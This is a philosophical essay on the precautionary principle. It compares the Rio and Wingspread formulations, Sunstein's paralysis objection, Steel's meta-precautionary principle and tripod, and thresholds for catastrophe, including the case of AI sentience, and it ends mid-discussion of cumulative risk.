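# Consistency and Proportionality in the Precautionary Principle

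## The precautionary principle and the charge that it defeats itself

The precautionary principle is the idea that a serious threat can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm. In policy, it matters most when regulators have to decide about a chemical, a crop or a power source years before the evidence is available. Much of its appeal comes from past cases in which regulators waited, such as asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time researchers had proved the connection between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

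The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and its *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". By the time he wrote, at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it, and the European Commission had formally adopted it. Sunstein, the principle's most prominent critic, objects among other things that its definitions are incompatible, and two texts from the 1990s show how much they can differ.

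### Rio and Wingspread

Governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 agreed on the milder text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

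That wording rules out only one excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. For example, a government that cites a tight budget instead still complies.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on the stronger text at a three-day meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they held that "precautionary measures should be taken" whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the activity's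 proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

Wingspread's wording is close to Rio's, but its requirements are much stricter. It covers any harm to human health or the environment, whereas Rio is limited to serious or irreversible damage. It also drops Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective. Most importantly, it makes precaution a duty, whereas Rio only removes a reason for avoiding it. It is unclear how heavy this duty is because, as Sunstein observes, that depends on what the proponent has to prove. Most companies could provide some evidence of safety, but requiring proof of harmlessness would stop nearly everything.

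Critics and defenders both sort the principle's many formulations into weak and strong readings. On the *weak* reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction in the face of a serious threat; the Rio Declaration is the standard example. On the *strong* reading, usually represented by the Wingspread Statement, precaution is mandatory when a hazard is serious and scientifically plausible.

### The dilemma objection

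The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the name "dilemma objection" for the charge that neither the weak nor the strong reading of the principle is useful. On this objection, the weak reading is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The strong reading is incoherent because protective measures carry their own risks, so a rule that prohibits risky steps will often prohibit the measures it requires.

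The less damaging half of the charge is that weak versions of the principle are trivial. Sunstein calls them a truism because people already fit smoke detectors and fasten seat belts against dangers they will probably never face. Yet he also reports a 1998 survey in which nearly one in five Americans agreed that nobody should take economically costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is really a problem. He grants, too, that well-organised private groups like to exploit the public's desire for certainty. The weak versions therefore have some use, but a regulator who accepts that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction still does not know whether to ban a substance, tax it, label it or pay for more research. A defender who wants the principle to settle such questions has to move towards the strong reading, which faces the more damaging half of the charge.

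### Sunstein's argument from paralysis

Sunstein reads the strong principle as obliging a government to regulate against any possible risk to the environment or to people's health and safety, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He requires only that the risk have some minimal scientific plausibility, so that one person's baseless claim cannot trigger the rule. His unusual objection is that this principle leads to no policy, rather than to bad policy, because it forbids regulation, inaction "and everything in between". He also writes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

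Sunstein's best-documented example is arsenic in American drinking water. The old standard allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted 10. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that, in the worst case, more than 100 people a year might die under the old limit, though the new one might save as few as six. On these figures alone, the strong principle plainly favours the stricter limit, but that limit would cost over $200 million a year, and two further risks follow from the cost.

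One risk is that people leave the water system. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that expensive treatment would push households onto private wells, where contamination is high. Its administrator described places in the West and Midwest where water companies had closed and people had dug wells with worse water than the companies had supplied. The other, more general risk is that a regulation that makes a society poorer may cause deaths somewhere in the population, even if nobody can identify the victims, because richer people tend to be healthier. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one such death range from $7 million to $50 million, with one of the more careful studies at $15 million. Sunstein uses the low figure and arrives at perhaps 30 deaths a year from the new standard, while the high figure would give four.

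Those numbers do not show that the 10-part limit was a mistake. The limit looks worthwhile if its cost leads to four or thirteen deaths and it might prevent a hundred, but terrible if its cost leads to thirty and it prevents six. Sunstein does not claim to know which comparison is right, and he concedes that researchers dispute whether regulatory cost affects mortality at all. His argument requires only that the risks be plausible. If a plausible risk of death is enough to forbid an option, then the strong principle forbids both the old limit and the new one, and it would also forbid 20 or 30 parts per billion. Comparing the death tolls might settle the matter, but the strong principle as he defines it does not allow that comparison.

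Precautions often carry risks of their own. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. Sunstein thinks people miss these risks because they look at one hazard at a time, usually the new or vivid one.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a weak version of the principle. The economist Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds two hidden assumptions in the argument: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically about equal. He objects that most formulations reserve precaution for severe dangers, and that the two sides were seldom balanced in the historical cases. His first point is a good defence of the Rio version, since the condition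 "serious or irreversible" would exclude many of the side effects that Sunstein collects. It is a weaker defence of the Wingspread version, which applies to any threat of harm. The Wingspread participants did ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action", but they gave no rule for choosing when each alternative threatened some harm. Randall's second point fails, at least as a defence of the strong principle, because a rule triggered by plausible risk alone takes no account of how unequal the risks are.

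### Manson and the many gods

Sunstein has to find a side effect for each regulation he discusses. In his 2002 article *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson makes an argument that doesn't require such research, though it applies to a narrower target. Turner and Hartzell explain it clearly. Manson considers what he calls the catastrophe principle: if nobody can rule out that an activity will lead to a catastrophe, people must take the precaution that would prevent it, even without evidence of the danger.

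This argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in the Christian God as a precaution, because unbelief might bring eternal suffering and even a slight possibility of so great a loss is decisive. The traditional reply is that other gods are possible, including one who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to protect themselves. Belief may therefore lead to the same catastrophe as unbelief, so the wager no longer favours either.

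The same result holds for environmental precautions as for belief. Someone might propose banning a new crop because it could conceivably set off an ecological collapse, but the ban could just as conceivably lead, by some unforeseen route, to a famine that the crop would have averted. The mere possibility of catastrophe therefore cannot compel a remedy that might also be catastrophic. Restricting the principle to remedies free of catastrophic risk does not help, because if a bare possibility is enough to rule out the activity, it also rules out every remedy.

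Manson's argument seems to me decisive against rules that apply whenever harm is merely possible, and it rules out many careless arguments about worst cases. But it doesn't affect rules that require evidence. If there is evidence that the crop spreads uncontrollably and none that banning it causes famine, the symmetry Manson relies on no longer holds.

### A case in which both options fail

A defender might try to avoid the problem by excluding bare possibilities and trivial harms. The rule would then be: *if there is scientific evidence that a policy could cause severe and widespread harm to health or the environment, do not adopt that policy.* One test case is a country that gets much of its electricity from nuclear plants and has only coal to replace them.

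Keeping nuclear plants open carries the risk of a major accident like Chernobyl, after which the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids banning the plants, because a ban means burning more coal, which pollutes the air and adds to global warming, and the evidence for severe harm is at least as good. Closing half the plants is forbidden too, since it leaves some risk of an accident and adds some coal smoke. The rule therefore forbids every option, even though none of these dangers is far-fetched or trivial.

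The contradiction depends on the country, however. If a country has enough sun, wind or falling water to replace its reactors cheaply, the ban no longer threatens severe harm, so the same rule recommends the ban without also recommending against it. Sunstein answers that such alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense, and they often do. But the expense will amount to severe and widespread harm in some cases and not in others. His argument shows that a precautionary rule *can* defeat itself, but to show that it always does, he needs the very permissive trigger he started with.

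### Why a sharper answer is necessary

Steel finds each of several earlier replies to the dilemma objection inadequate. The most popular adds a *de minimis* condition, a fixed threshold of evidence below which the principle does not apply. This fails in the nuclear case because the evidence for both harms exceeds any sensible threshold, so the contradiction returns.

The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that precaution always belongs to a context in which one danger is salient. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objects that nothing justifies leaving resistance out. If routine prescription breeds resistance, that is a reason to reconsider it, and a defence that ignores side effects supports Sunstein's diagnosis of tunnel vision.

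Others have appealed to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, hoping that this would count against the risky activity. Steel thinks it counts against restricting the activity instead. When a government agency restricts a chemical, it is acting, so the government does any harm that results from the restriction but only fails to prevent harm from the chemical.

That leaves *proportionality*, the familiar requirement that a precaution fit the plausibility and severity of the threat. Its defenders stress that the principle can support many measures milder than a ban. Steel agrees but thinks this is not enough, because a tax or a partial restriction may also have side effects serious enough to trigger the rule. He still regards proportionality as the key to the problem, provided someone states it precisely enough to test a precaution against it.

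Steel's own answer has three parts, which apply in order. The *meta-precautionary principle* first excludes decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. What he calls the tripod then specifies the harm that must threaten, the evidence there must be for it, and the precaution that follows. Finally, proportionality tests that precaution in two ways. *Consistency* requires that the rule used to justify the precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly be preferred.

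## Rejecting decision rules that stall under uncertainty

Steel's meta-precautionary principle excludes decision methods that scientific uncertainty can paralyse and leaves the choice of policy to the remaining methods. It constrains how policies are chosen, as did an executive order that Neil Manson recalls in his review of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The order, which Ronald Reagan signed in February 1981, required US federal agencies to put every new regulation through cost-benefit analysis before approving it. Agencies had to use this method when they set limits on pollutants, but the order did not set the limits itself.

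In its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001), the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a limit for arsenic of 10 parts per billion, alongside an unenforceable goal of zero. It could have picked 20 or stayed at 50. Steel's meta-precautionary principle does not determine which limit to choose, but it excludes some rules for choosing one. Sunstein, writing for the Cato Institute, noted a serious dispute about how dangerous low levels of arsenic are. Under a rule to keep the old limit until toxicologists settled that dispute, the agency might have kept it indefinitely. The principle excludes that rule, but not one that would have led the agency to 20.

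Christian Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, points out that others had already stated much the same idea as Steel's requirement, calling it a "weak" or "argumentative" precautionary principle. Steel's requirement is harder to evade than the Rio Declaration's ban on using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, because it applies to the decision rule. An official can follow a bad rule for decades without mentioning uncertainty, by reporting each year that nobody has demonstrated the benefits of acting.

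### Why the requirement is not trivial

Steel answers the charge of triviality by citing a respectable-looking rule from cost-benefit analysis that his requirement excludes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysts using this method estimate each policy's possible outcomes and their probabilities. They value every outcome in money, including deaths and damage to nature, by what people would pay to avoid it or accept as compensation. They then multiply each value by its probability, add up the results and recommend the policy with the highest expected net benefit.

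Steel attacks the rule that a precaution is justified only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Suppose a factory's solvent might contaminate an aquifer and do $10 billion of damage, and filters costing $20 million would remove the danger. The filters are worth buying if the chance of contamination is above 1 in 500. One toxicologist puts it at 1 in 100, which makes the expected benefit $100 million. Another puts it at 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected benefit $1 million. As long as both estimates are defensible, nobody can show whether the filters are worth their cost. The rule places the burden of proof only on the side that wants precaution, so the factory operates without filters.

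The demand for proof causes the stall here, not the weighing of costs and benefits. An analyst could drop the demand, choose a middle estimate and get an answer at once, but the answer may depend on how she calculates the middle. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, which favours the filters. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000, which counts against them. According to Munthe, Steel similarly complains that when numbers are missing, standard risk analysis either falls back on ad hoc solutions of doubtful merit or gives no answer.

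That complaint is fair but separate. A method that gives an arbitrary answer has not stalled, so the meta-precautionary principle alone cannot exclude cost-benefit analysis based on best guesses. Manson describes its target more narrowly, as the *exclusive* use of cost-benefit analysis. Even so, the principle is not trivial, because people do hold the view it excludes. The Americans who wanted no costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" asked for a stricter burden of proof than the one in the factory example.

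In *The precautionary principle* (2006), Katie Steele doubts that the principle needs to challenge standard decision rules. She thinks it offers guidance on how to set up a decision problem: compare each act with the feasible alternatives, and include outcomes that are scientifically uncertain. An agency that followed her advice would include the aquifer in its analysis from the start. It would still need to know what to do if the analysis gave no clear result, and Daniel Steel's requirement adds to her guidance on that point.

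A rule can pass the filter without being a good one, and two rules that pass can disagree. The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. According to one scientific opinion, the treatment is necessary and works. According to another, the lake will recover anyway, and according to a third, it will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the treatment's side effects on land animals at −5. The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the best worst case. It recommends doing nothing, because the worst case is then −12, compared with −17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. It recommends treatment, because treating can turn out at most 5 points worse than doing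 nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 points worse than treating. Neither rule stalls when probabilities are missing, because neither uses them, but a lake manager who knows only that both rules are admissible still does not know what to do. Colin Klein, who adopts Steel's reading of the principle as a norm about norms, therefore expects laws based on it to be coarser than one would hope.

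### What Steel means by scientific uncertainty

Decision theorists usually say that people face *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Many writers apply the precautionary principle only to uncertainty in that sense. Steel instead defines scientific uncertainty as the absence of a model whose predictive ability for the task in question is "empirically well confirmed" (p. 101 of his book, quoted in Thomas Boyer-Kassem, 2019, *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*).

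The two definitions classify the factory case differently. Each toxicologist has a probability, so each could claim to be dealing with risk. But if neither one's model has a record of predicting contamination at similar sites, Steel would call the matter scientifically uncertain. His definition therefore prevents a regulator from escaping the principle by writing down a number that nobody has reason to trust. The phrase "for the task in question" also matters, because a model may accurately predict how a solvent moves through sand and still be useless for predicting how many people the solvent will make ill.

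Toxicologists often lack a reliable way to predict a chemical's effect on people from its effect on animals, but they can still set exposure limits. They take a level of exposure that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by an uncertainty factor, usually 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams, the limit for people becomes half a milligram. According to the encyclopedia, the factor is a default, not a finding about the chemical, and toxicologists can replace it when they have better information.

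On a strict reading of Steel's definition, nearly every regulatory decision would count as uncertain. Confirmation comes in degrees, as Boyer-Kassem notes, and few models used in environmental policy predict as well as an insurer's tables of car accidents. The same test must apply to the costs of regulation. Sunstein's figures for how many deaths the expense of an arsenic standard might cause ran from four to thirty, a range that hardly suggests a well-confirmed model. A regulator misapplies the definition by dismissing weak estimates of harm from a chemical while accepting equally weak estimates of harm from restricting it, or the reverse.

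Boyer-Kassem also asks how Steel's principle relates to ordinary risk aversion. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain loss of $1 to a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000, even though the toss is better on average. If losing $1,000 counts as a catastrophe, the precautionary principle seems to recommend the same choice. But the probabilities are fully known, so a standard theory already covers this case. Because Steel treats uncertainty as a matter of degree, he needs to explain how his principle relates to that theory as the evidence improves and both come to apply. Boyer-Kassem finds no such explanation in the book.

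### The historical argument

According to Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, Steel bases the case against rules that stall on the record of environmental policy, finding unconvincing the ethical argument that health and the environment take priority over economic values. Governments have often responded to serious problems only after long and costly delays, and have relatively seldom rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. Steel concludes that policy has leaned towards delay, and that the meta-precautionary principle would move it towards "greater balance".

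The argument is an induction, so it depends on an accurate record and a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Steel defends the step from past to future, and argues that the cases that would count against him, in which governments took too much precaution, were rare or did little damage. He also criticizes risk trade-off analysis, the study of the unintended effects of regulation. He says its practitioners look for harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones, which makes precaution look more dangerous than it is. Manson objects that this is a complaint about the people who have used the method so far, and that an even-handed analyst could use it well. He is right about the method, but the historical argument depends on how it has been used. If analysts recorded only the bad effects of past regulations, the list of harmful regulations is probably too long.

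The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects many cases from 1896 to 2000 in which regulators failed to act and harmful consequences followed. The agency concedes that nobody could have foreseen the harm in some of these cases. Those cases give Steel little help, since no rule for handling evidence would have prompted action before there was any evidence. His argument rests on the other cases, in which regulators ignored early warnings or even, in the agency's phrase, "loud and late" ones. One of the agency's lessons is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern, which is close to Steel's requirement.

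The weak point is the claim that harmful over-regulation has been rare. People who fall ill from asbestos eventually appear in medical statistics, but patients who would have lived had regulators approved a drug sooner are much harder to count, which may explain some of the apparent rarity. The pattern may also not last. If regulators were slow in the past because they demanded too much proof, reforming them removes that cause, and the old record becomes a poorer guide to what they will do. Neither point reverses the conclusion about rules that *cannot* lead to action under uncertainty, but both count more heavily against using the same history to justify ever stricter precautions.

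### How far the history reaches

Boyer-Kassem's main objection is that Steel uses the principle far more widely than the historical record he cites allows. Boyer-Kassem reads that record as supporting precaution by policymakers against catastrophes to health or the environment, where there is a plausible mechanism for the harm. Steel refuses to limit the principle to catastrophes or to fix any standard of evidence, and he also discusses pre-emptive war and an individual's decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Evidence that environmental regulators have been slow to act does not show whether generals are too slow to attack, and a principle that encouraged generals to strike first on incomplete evidence could be disastrous.

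Steel partly answers these complaints, though he answers the one about flexibility better than the one about subject matter. He presents his book as an interpretation of the principle for environmental policy, and the historical argument covers that use. The flexible standards of harm and evidence belong to particular versions of the principle, which must also pass his proportionality test. Extending the historical argument to another field requires showing that decision-makers in that field have also tended to wait too long. Boyer-Kassem suggests a possible model: a driver who knows that he habitually overrates his own skill has a personal record that justifies extra caution. Economic policy might have a suitable record too. Anyone who wants to use the argument against waiting for evidence in AI policy needs to show a similar record in that field.

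### Whether history can do without ethics

Munthe, who has written his own book on the ethics of precaution, thinks Steel's theory "hangs in the air normatively speaking". A historian can establish that a government waited thirty years to restrict a substance and that people died, but calling the delay a mistake also requires judging that the deaths mattered more than whatever the delay preserved. Munthe also worries about circularity. It is uncertain whether applying the precautionary principle would have made things better, so anyone arguing from past failures seems to assume that precaution works, which is part of what they are trying to establish.

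Steel keeps ethics out to avoid "controversial ethical theory baggage" (p. 94, quoted by Munthe). This is a reasonable strategy for the meta-precautionary principle alone. People who disagree about almost everything in moral theory can agree that it was bad to let workers breathe asbestos for decades after the warnings. The charge of circularity is also weaker in such cases, because one can see without assuming the precautionary principle that fewer people would have inhaled the fibres if governments had restricted them earlier.

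Munthe's objection is much stronger when it concerns how much precaution to take. Two governments could both reject rules that stall, and one could then spend ten times as much as the other to prevent the same harm. They could not learn from history which of them was right. Munthe argues that Steel needs ethics here, and that Steel's theory would combine well with an ethical one. The meta-precautionary principle allows that combination.

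### Counting the same harm repeatedly

Steel intends the precautionary principle to guide scientists as well as regulators, and Manson thinks this unfairly biases the process against new technology. In his example, scientists who follow Steel let concern for health and the environment influence their standards of evidence, so they are more likely to report that a genetically modified crop may be harmful. Their report goes to regulators whose government has told them to use a precautionary rule, and the regulators pick a version designed for such crops. The same possible harm has then counted against the crop two or three times.

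Steel wrote before Manson's review, but his text provides the basis for an answer. He argues that scientists cannot avoid deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this decision should depend on which error would be worse, regulating a safe product or approving a harmful one. A scientist who demands strong proof of harm has therefore also made a value judgment, one that favours the crop. Steel also holds that values must never override the pursuit of truth, so a scientist may set a higher bar for declaring the crop safe but may not invent or hide results. Choosing a rule that doesn't stall only ensures that weak evidence can be considered, without adding weight to any harm.

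This answers one of Manson's three objections but leaves the other two. Suppose toxicologists divide the safe animal dose by 100, and regulators, unaware of this or not satisfied with it, divide the result by 10 to be careful. The final limit is a thousand times below the animal dose, although nobody decided that a factor of a thousand was appropriate. Steel's separate roles for the principle do not prevent this. Scientists could address it simply by reporting the unadjusted result next to the adjusted one, so that regulators can see how much caution the figure already includes before they add more.

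### Checking whether a rule would stall

According to the encyclopedia, the meta-precautionary principle requires that uncertainty neither make a precautionary rule inapplicable nor lead to continual delay. One can test a proposed rule by identifying what someone must know before the rule allows a precaution, then checking whether any well-confirmed model can provide that knowledge. If none can, the next step is to assume that further research will fail too and work out what the rule would recommend in ten years.

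| Proposed rule | Result if the evidence never improves | Does it stall? |
|---|---|---|
| Take a precaution only once someone shows that its benefits exceed its costs | No precaution, however serious the threat | Yes |
| Choose the policy with the best expected result on current best estimates | A decision now, perhaps an arbitrary one | No, provided that analysts can make estimates |
| Divide the acceptable animal dose by 100 | A limit now | No |
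| Study the substance further before deciding | More study | Yes |
| Study it for three years, then restrict it unless the producer has provided specified evidence of safety | A restriction after three years | No |

The two rules about further study differ only in what happens when the research is inconclusive. Research can be a sensible precaution, and Manson lists it among the remedies a version of the principle may recommend. But it needs a deadline that falls before the harm would become hard to undo, and a decision that takes effect if the deadline passes without an answer.

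A rule can pass this test and still recommend doing nothing. If it requires a plausible mechanism for the harm and nobody can describe one, "no precaution" is a decision based on the evidence, and it would change if someone found a mechanism. Sunstein's strong principle also passes, since it forbids options without requiring better evidence, but it is flawed because it forbids every option.

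## Stating the threat, the evidence and the remedy

A regulator who has rejected rules that prevent a decision still needs a rule for the case at hand. Steel's tripod is a template for such rules: if an activity threatens *this harm* (the harm condition), and there is *this much evidence* for the threat (the knowledge condition), take *this precaution*. Steel calls each way of filling in the three blanks a version of the precautionary principle.

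The name "tripod" comes from the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reviewed the principle's many formulations in international law. His *Third Leg of the Tripod* compares the principle to Apollo's tripod, which could not have supported the priestess at Delphi on two legs. He writes that the principle would be "utterly meaningless" without the element of action. Manson had found the same three parts in 2002. According to Turner and Hartzell, he showed that changing any of these parts can produce different formulations of the principle.

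### Two versions for one salmon farm

Turner and Hartzell mention genetically modified salmon that might escape from fish farms as a case where both the likelihood and the severity of harm are hard to estimate. Suppose a company wants to raise such salmon in sea cages in a fjord where wild salmon spawn. In laboratory trials, the modified fish mate with wild ones and many of the offspring die young, so escapes could in theory destroy the wild stock. No modified salmon has escaped yet. The regulator is choosing between two versions of the principle that differ only in the evidence they require.

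| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Loss of a wild salmon stock | Loss of a wild salmon stock |
| Knowledge condition | A scientifically plausible mechanism | An observed decline in a wild stock after an escape |
| Recommended precaution | The company raises the fish in tanks on land | The company raises the fish in tanks on land |
| Verdict on the sea cages | Not allowed | Allowed |

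Version B would lead to action only after escaped fish had damaged a wild stock, when moving the remaining fish into tanks could do little to help it. Turner and Hartzell make the general point that if the knowledge condition is too demanding, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was introduced for.

Changing either of the other elements also changes the result. If the harm condition were "any harm to wild fish", Version A would probably require ordinary salmon farms to move into tanks as well. If the required precaution were using sterile fish, the company could keep its cages.

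A weak knowledge condition also has a drawback. Turner and Hartzell observe that the less evidence a version of the principle requires, the less anyone will know about which precautions work. Sterile salmon that escape can't interbreed with wild salmon, but they still eat the wild salmon's food. Tanks prevent both harms because they prevent the escape. A version that applies on thin evidence should therefore recommend a precaution that works however the harm would come about.

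A precaution can also produce evidence about the threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Randall, the economist who criticised Sunstein's argument, gives remedies this second function. He thinks that the more likely a remedy is to produce such evidence, the less evidence one should require before using it, and the smaller the threat can be. On his view, a regulator could order a small trial with tagged sterile fish on weaker grounds than she would need for a permanent ban on cages.

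A version of the principle should also name who has to act. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread Statement leaves open who must take precautions and who pays for them. In the table, the company takes the precautions and pays for them.

The encyclopedia describes Steel's procedure for choosing among the many possible versions. The regulator first picks a safety target, such as at least 2,000 adult salmon returning to the fjord each year, and defines the harm as missing it. She then picks the least demanding knowledge condition under which the version doesn't recommend against its own precaution. This order keeps her from demanding stronger evidence merely because she dislikes the remedy.

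### One adjustable principle or many separate ones

Salmon, solvents and power plants will need different versions, which may not all belong to one principle. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, the Hartzell of Turner and Hartzell, later argued in *From 'the' Precautionary Principle to Precautionary Principles* (2013) that people should stop referring to "the" precautionary principle and defend distinct principles of limited scope. The encyclopedia describes one of hers, which covers only catastrophic threats. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much someone must know before acting, and what makes a precaution appropriate. In a separate procedure, decision-makers identify every available precaution, assess how effective each would be and name who is responsible for taking it.

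Steel does not think this is "a stable position". If something makes all these principles precautionary, they have a common core, and a philosopher should try to state it. If nothing does, people can attach the label to any rule, and treaties that require states to follow the precautionary principle are empty. Steel's common core is the tripod plus the limits on how one may specify its three elements. He keeps the elements adjustable so that one principle can cover very different cases.

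His point about treaties is the weaker part of the argument. A treaty usually states its own harm condition, as the Rio Declaration does with "serious or irreversible damage", so a government can know roughly what it has signed even if nothing unites the treaties. But Steel's view has a practical advantage. Suppose an agency restricts salmon farms based on a plausible mechanism but demands field evidence before it restricts a pesticide that threatens the same stock. The agency owes the salmon farmers an explanation if it is following two versions of one principle, but it is less clear that it owes them anything if it is following two separate principles.

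Officials can also abuse the adjustable elements, because someone who can change all three can often find a version of the principle that gives the verdict she wanted. Steel's procedure makes this harder but does not prevent it, because an official who must set the safety target first can still set it with the verdict in mind.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Manson ended his 2002 article by challenging the principle's defenders to produce a version with clearly defined concepts. "Catastrophe" and "irreversible" are two of the hardest to define.

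Irreversibility needs defining, even though it looks like the more factual of the two. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He considers two more useful readings. On the first, avoiding irreversible harm means paying to keep options open for a future nobody can predict. On the second, a loss is irreversible when what is lost was distinctive or unique. A loss in the fjord can be irreversible on the second reading but not the first. If biologists have moved some of the wild salmon to a hatchery, the fjord can still be restocked, but it may have lost a wild population unlike any other.

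Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. Roughly, a physicist calls the mixing of a solvent into groundwater irreversible because the two will not separate by themselves, but that is also true of milk in tea. A doctor means that no treatment will restore the patient. In economic contexts the word may mean only that restoration would cost too much, a judgment that depends on what people value.

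Defining "catastrophe" raises a different difficulty, because many harms come in degrees. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson examines a rule that puts avoiding catastrophe before everything else. He imagines a government in a pandemic that regards an exact number of additional intensive care patients as catastrophic. All its advisers predict that, without a lockdown, the number will at worst be one short of that threshold. If a fringe expert then predicts one more patient, the economic benefits that had justified staying open no longer count under the rule. Setting the threshold at the number of available beds gives it a rationale, but exceeding it by one still leaves only one patient without a bed. Stefánsson grants that harms such as extinction or the collapse of an ecosystem may be different in kind from near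 misses, although he notes that some would dispute this even about extinction.

Turner and Hartzell suspect that no definition will help. They tried several ways of making the Wingspread Statement more precise, and each made it less plausible, so they concluded that its plausibility probably depends on its vagueness. They accept that a vague principle can still unite people who care about the environment and future generations, but it cannot be used to decide cases.

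That conclusion is persuasive for a single formula meant to cover every case, but less so for a version written for one fjord, where "fewer than 2,000 returning adults" is clear. A critic can still ask why the number isn't 2,500, but any numerical limit, such as a speed limit, is open to the same question. The jump in requirements at the threshold is a more serious problem. A regulator can reduce it by using several versions, so that each threshold makes a smaller difference to what the company has to do. One version might require sterile fish when the stock could fall below 2,000, and another might require tanks when it could fall below 500.

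### When nobody can tell whether the evidence is enough

Even a precise threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a case falls above or below it. Tom McClelland's *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for rules about AI systems that might be *sentient*, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad. The precautionary principle he considers requires protection that imposes little burden for any AI whose probability of sentience is above some threshold. Jonathan Birch, who defends this approach, gives no number and asks instead whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore".

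McClelland objects that any estimate of this probability has a large margin of error. Researchers disagree about which features are signs of consciousness, how much weight each deserves, and whether they are evidence of consciousness in a machine. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the best estimate for some system is 3%, but defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. Nobody can then be confident whether the rule applies. McClelland doubts that better measurements will help, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation.

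A moratorium has a similar problem. Some philosophers propose that nobody build AI whose consciousness is uncertain, so that nobody has to estimate probabilities. But developers would still have to separate systems that certainly lack consciousness from those that might have it. McClelland notes that some people confidently place current language models in the first group, while others are less sure.

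One reply is to add a tie-break that protects the system if the highest defensible estimate is above the threshold. In the example that estimate is 20%, so the system gets protection. The rule now gives an answer no matter how wide the range is, so it passes Steel's test for rules that stall. But with ranges this wide the rule might cover a great many machines, and McClelland warns that even precautions that take few resources can add up to a real loss for people and animals. People will also disagree about which estimates are defensible. The tie-break is reasonable when precautions take almost no resources, and it becomes harder to defend as they take more.

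McClelland suggests that researchers instead ask whether an AI has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it isn't sentient, and no precautions are necessary. Similarly, biologists can rule out that sharks experience colour without deciding whether sharks are conscious, because sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. McClelland concedes that this approach only helps to rule out sentience. If an AI does have such states, we still don't know whether it is conscious, so he favours not building such systems over building them and taking precautions.

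The same approach works better in the fjord case. Nobody knows the probability needed to apply a knowledge condition such as "a 5% chance of destroying the stock", but biologists can check within a season a condition such as "the modified fish breed with wild fish in a test tank".

### Risks that add up

The examples so far each concern one decision, but regulators usually face a series, such as an application for a second salmon farm after the first. Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that risks large enough to trigger a precautionary principle typically accumulate over time, so a principle applied to one act at a time will often miss them.

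Suppose a project consists of 50 steps, each with an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and the version of the precautionary principle in force requires a precaution when the chance reaches 1%. The chance of completing all 50 steps safely is 0.998 to the 50th power, or about 90.5%. The project therefore has about a 9.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, more than nine times the threshold, but the rule doesn't require a precaution at any step.

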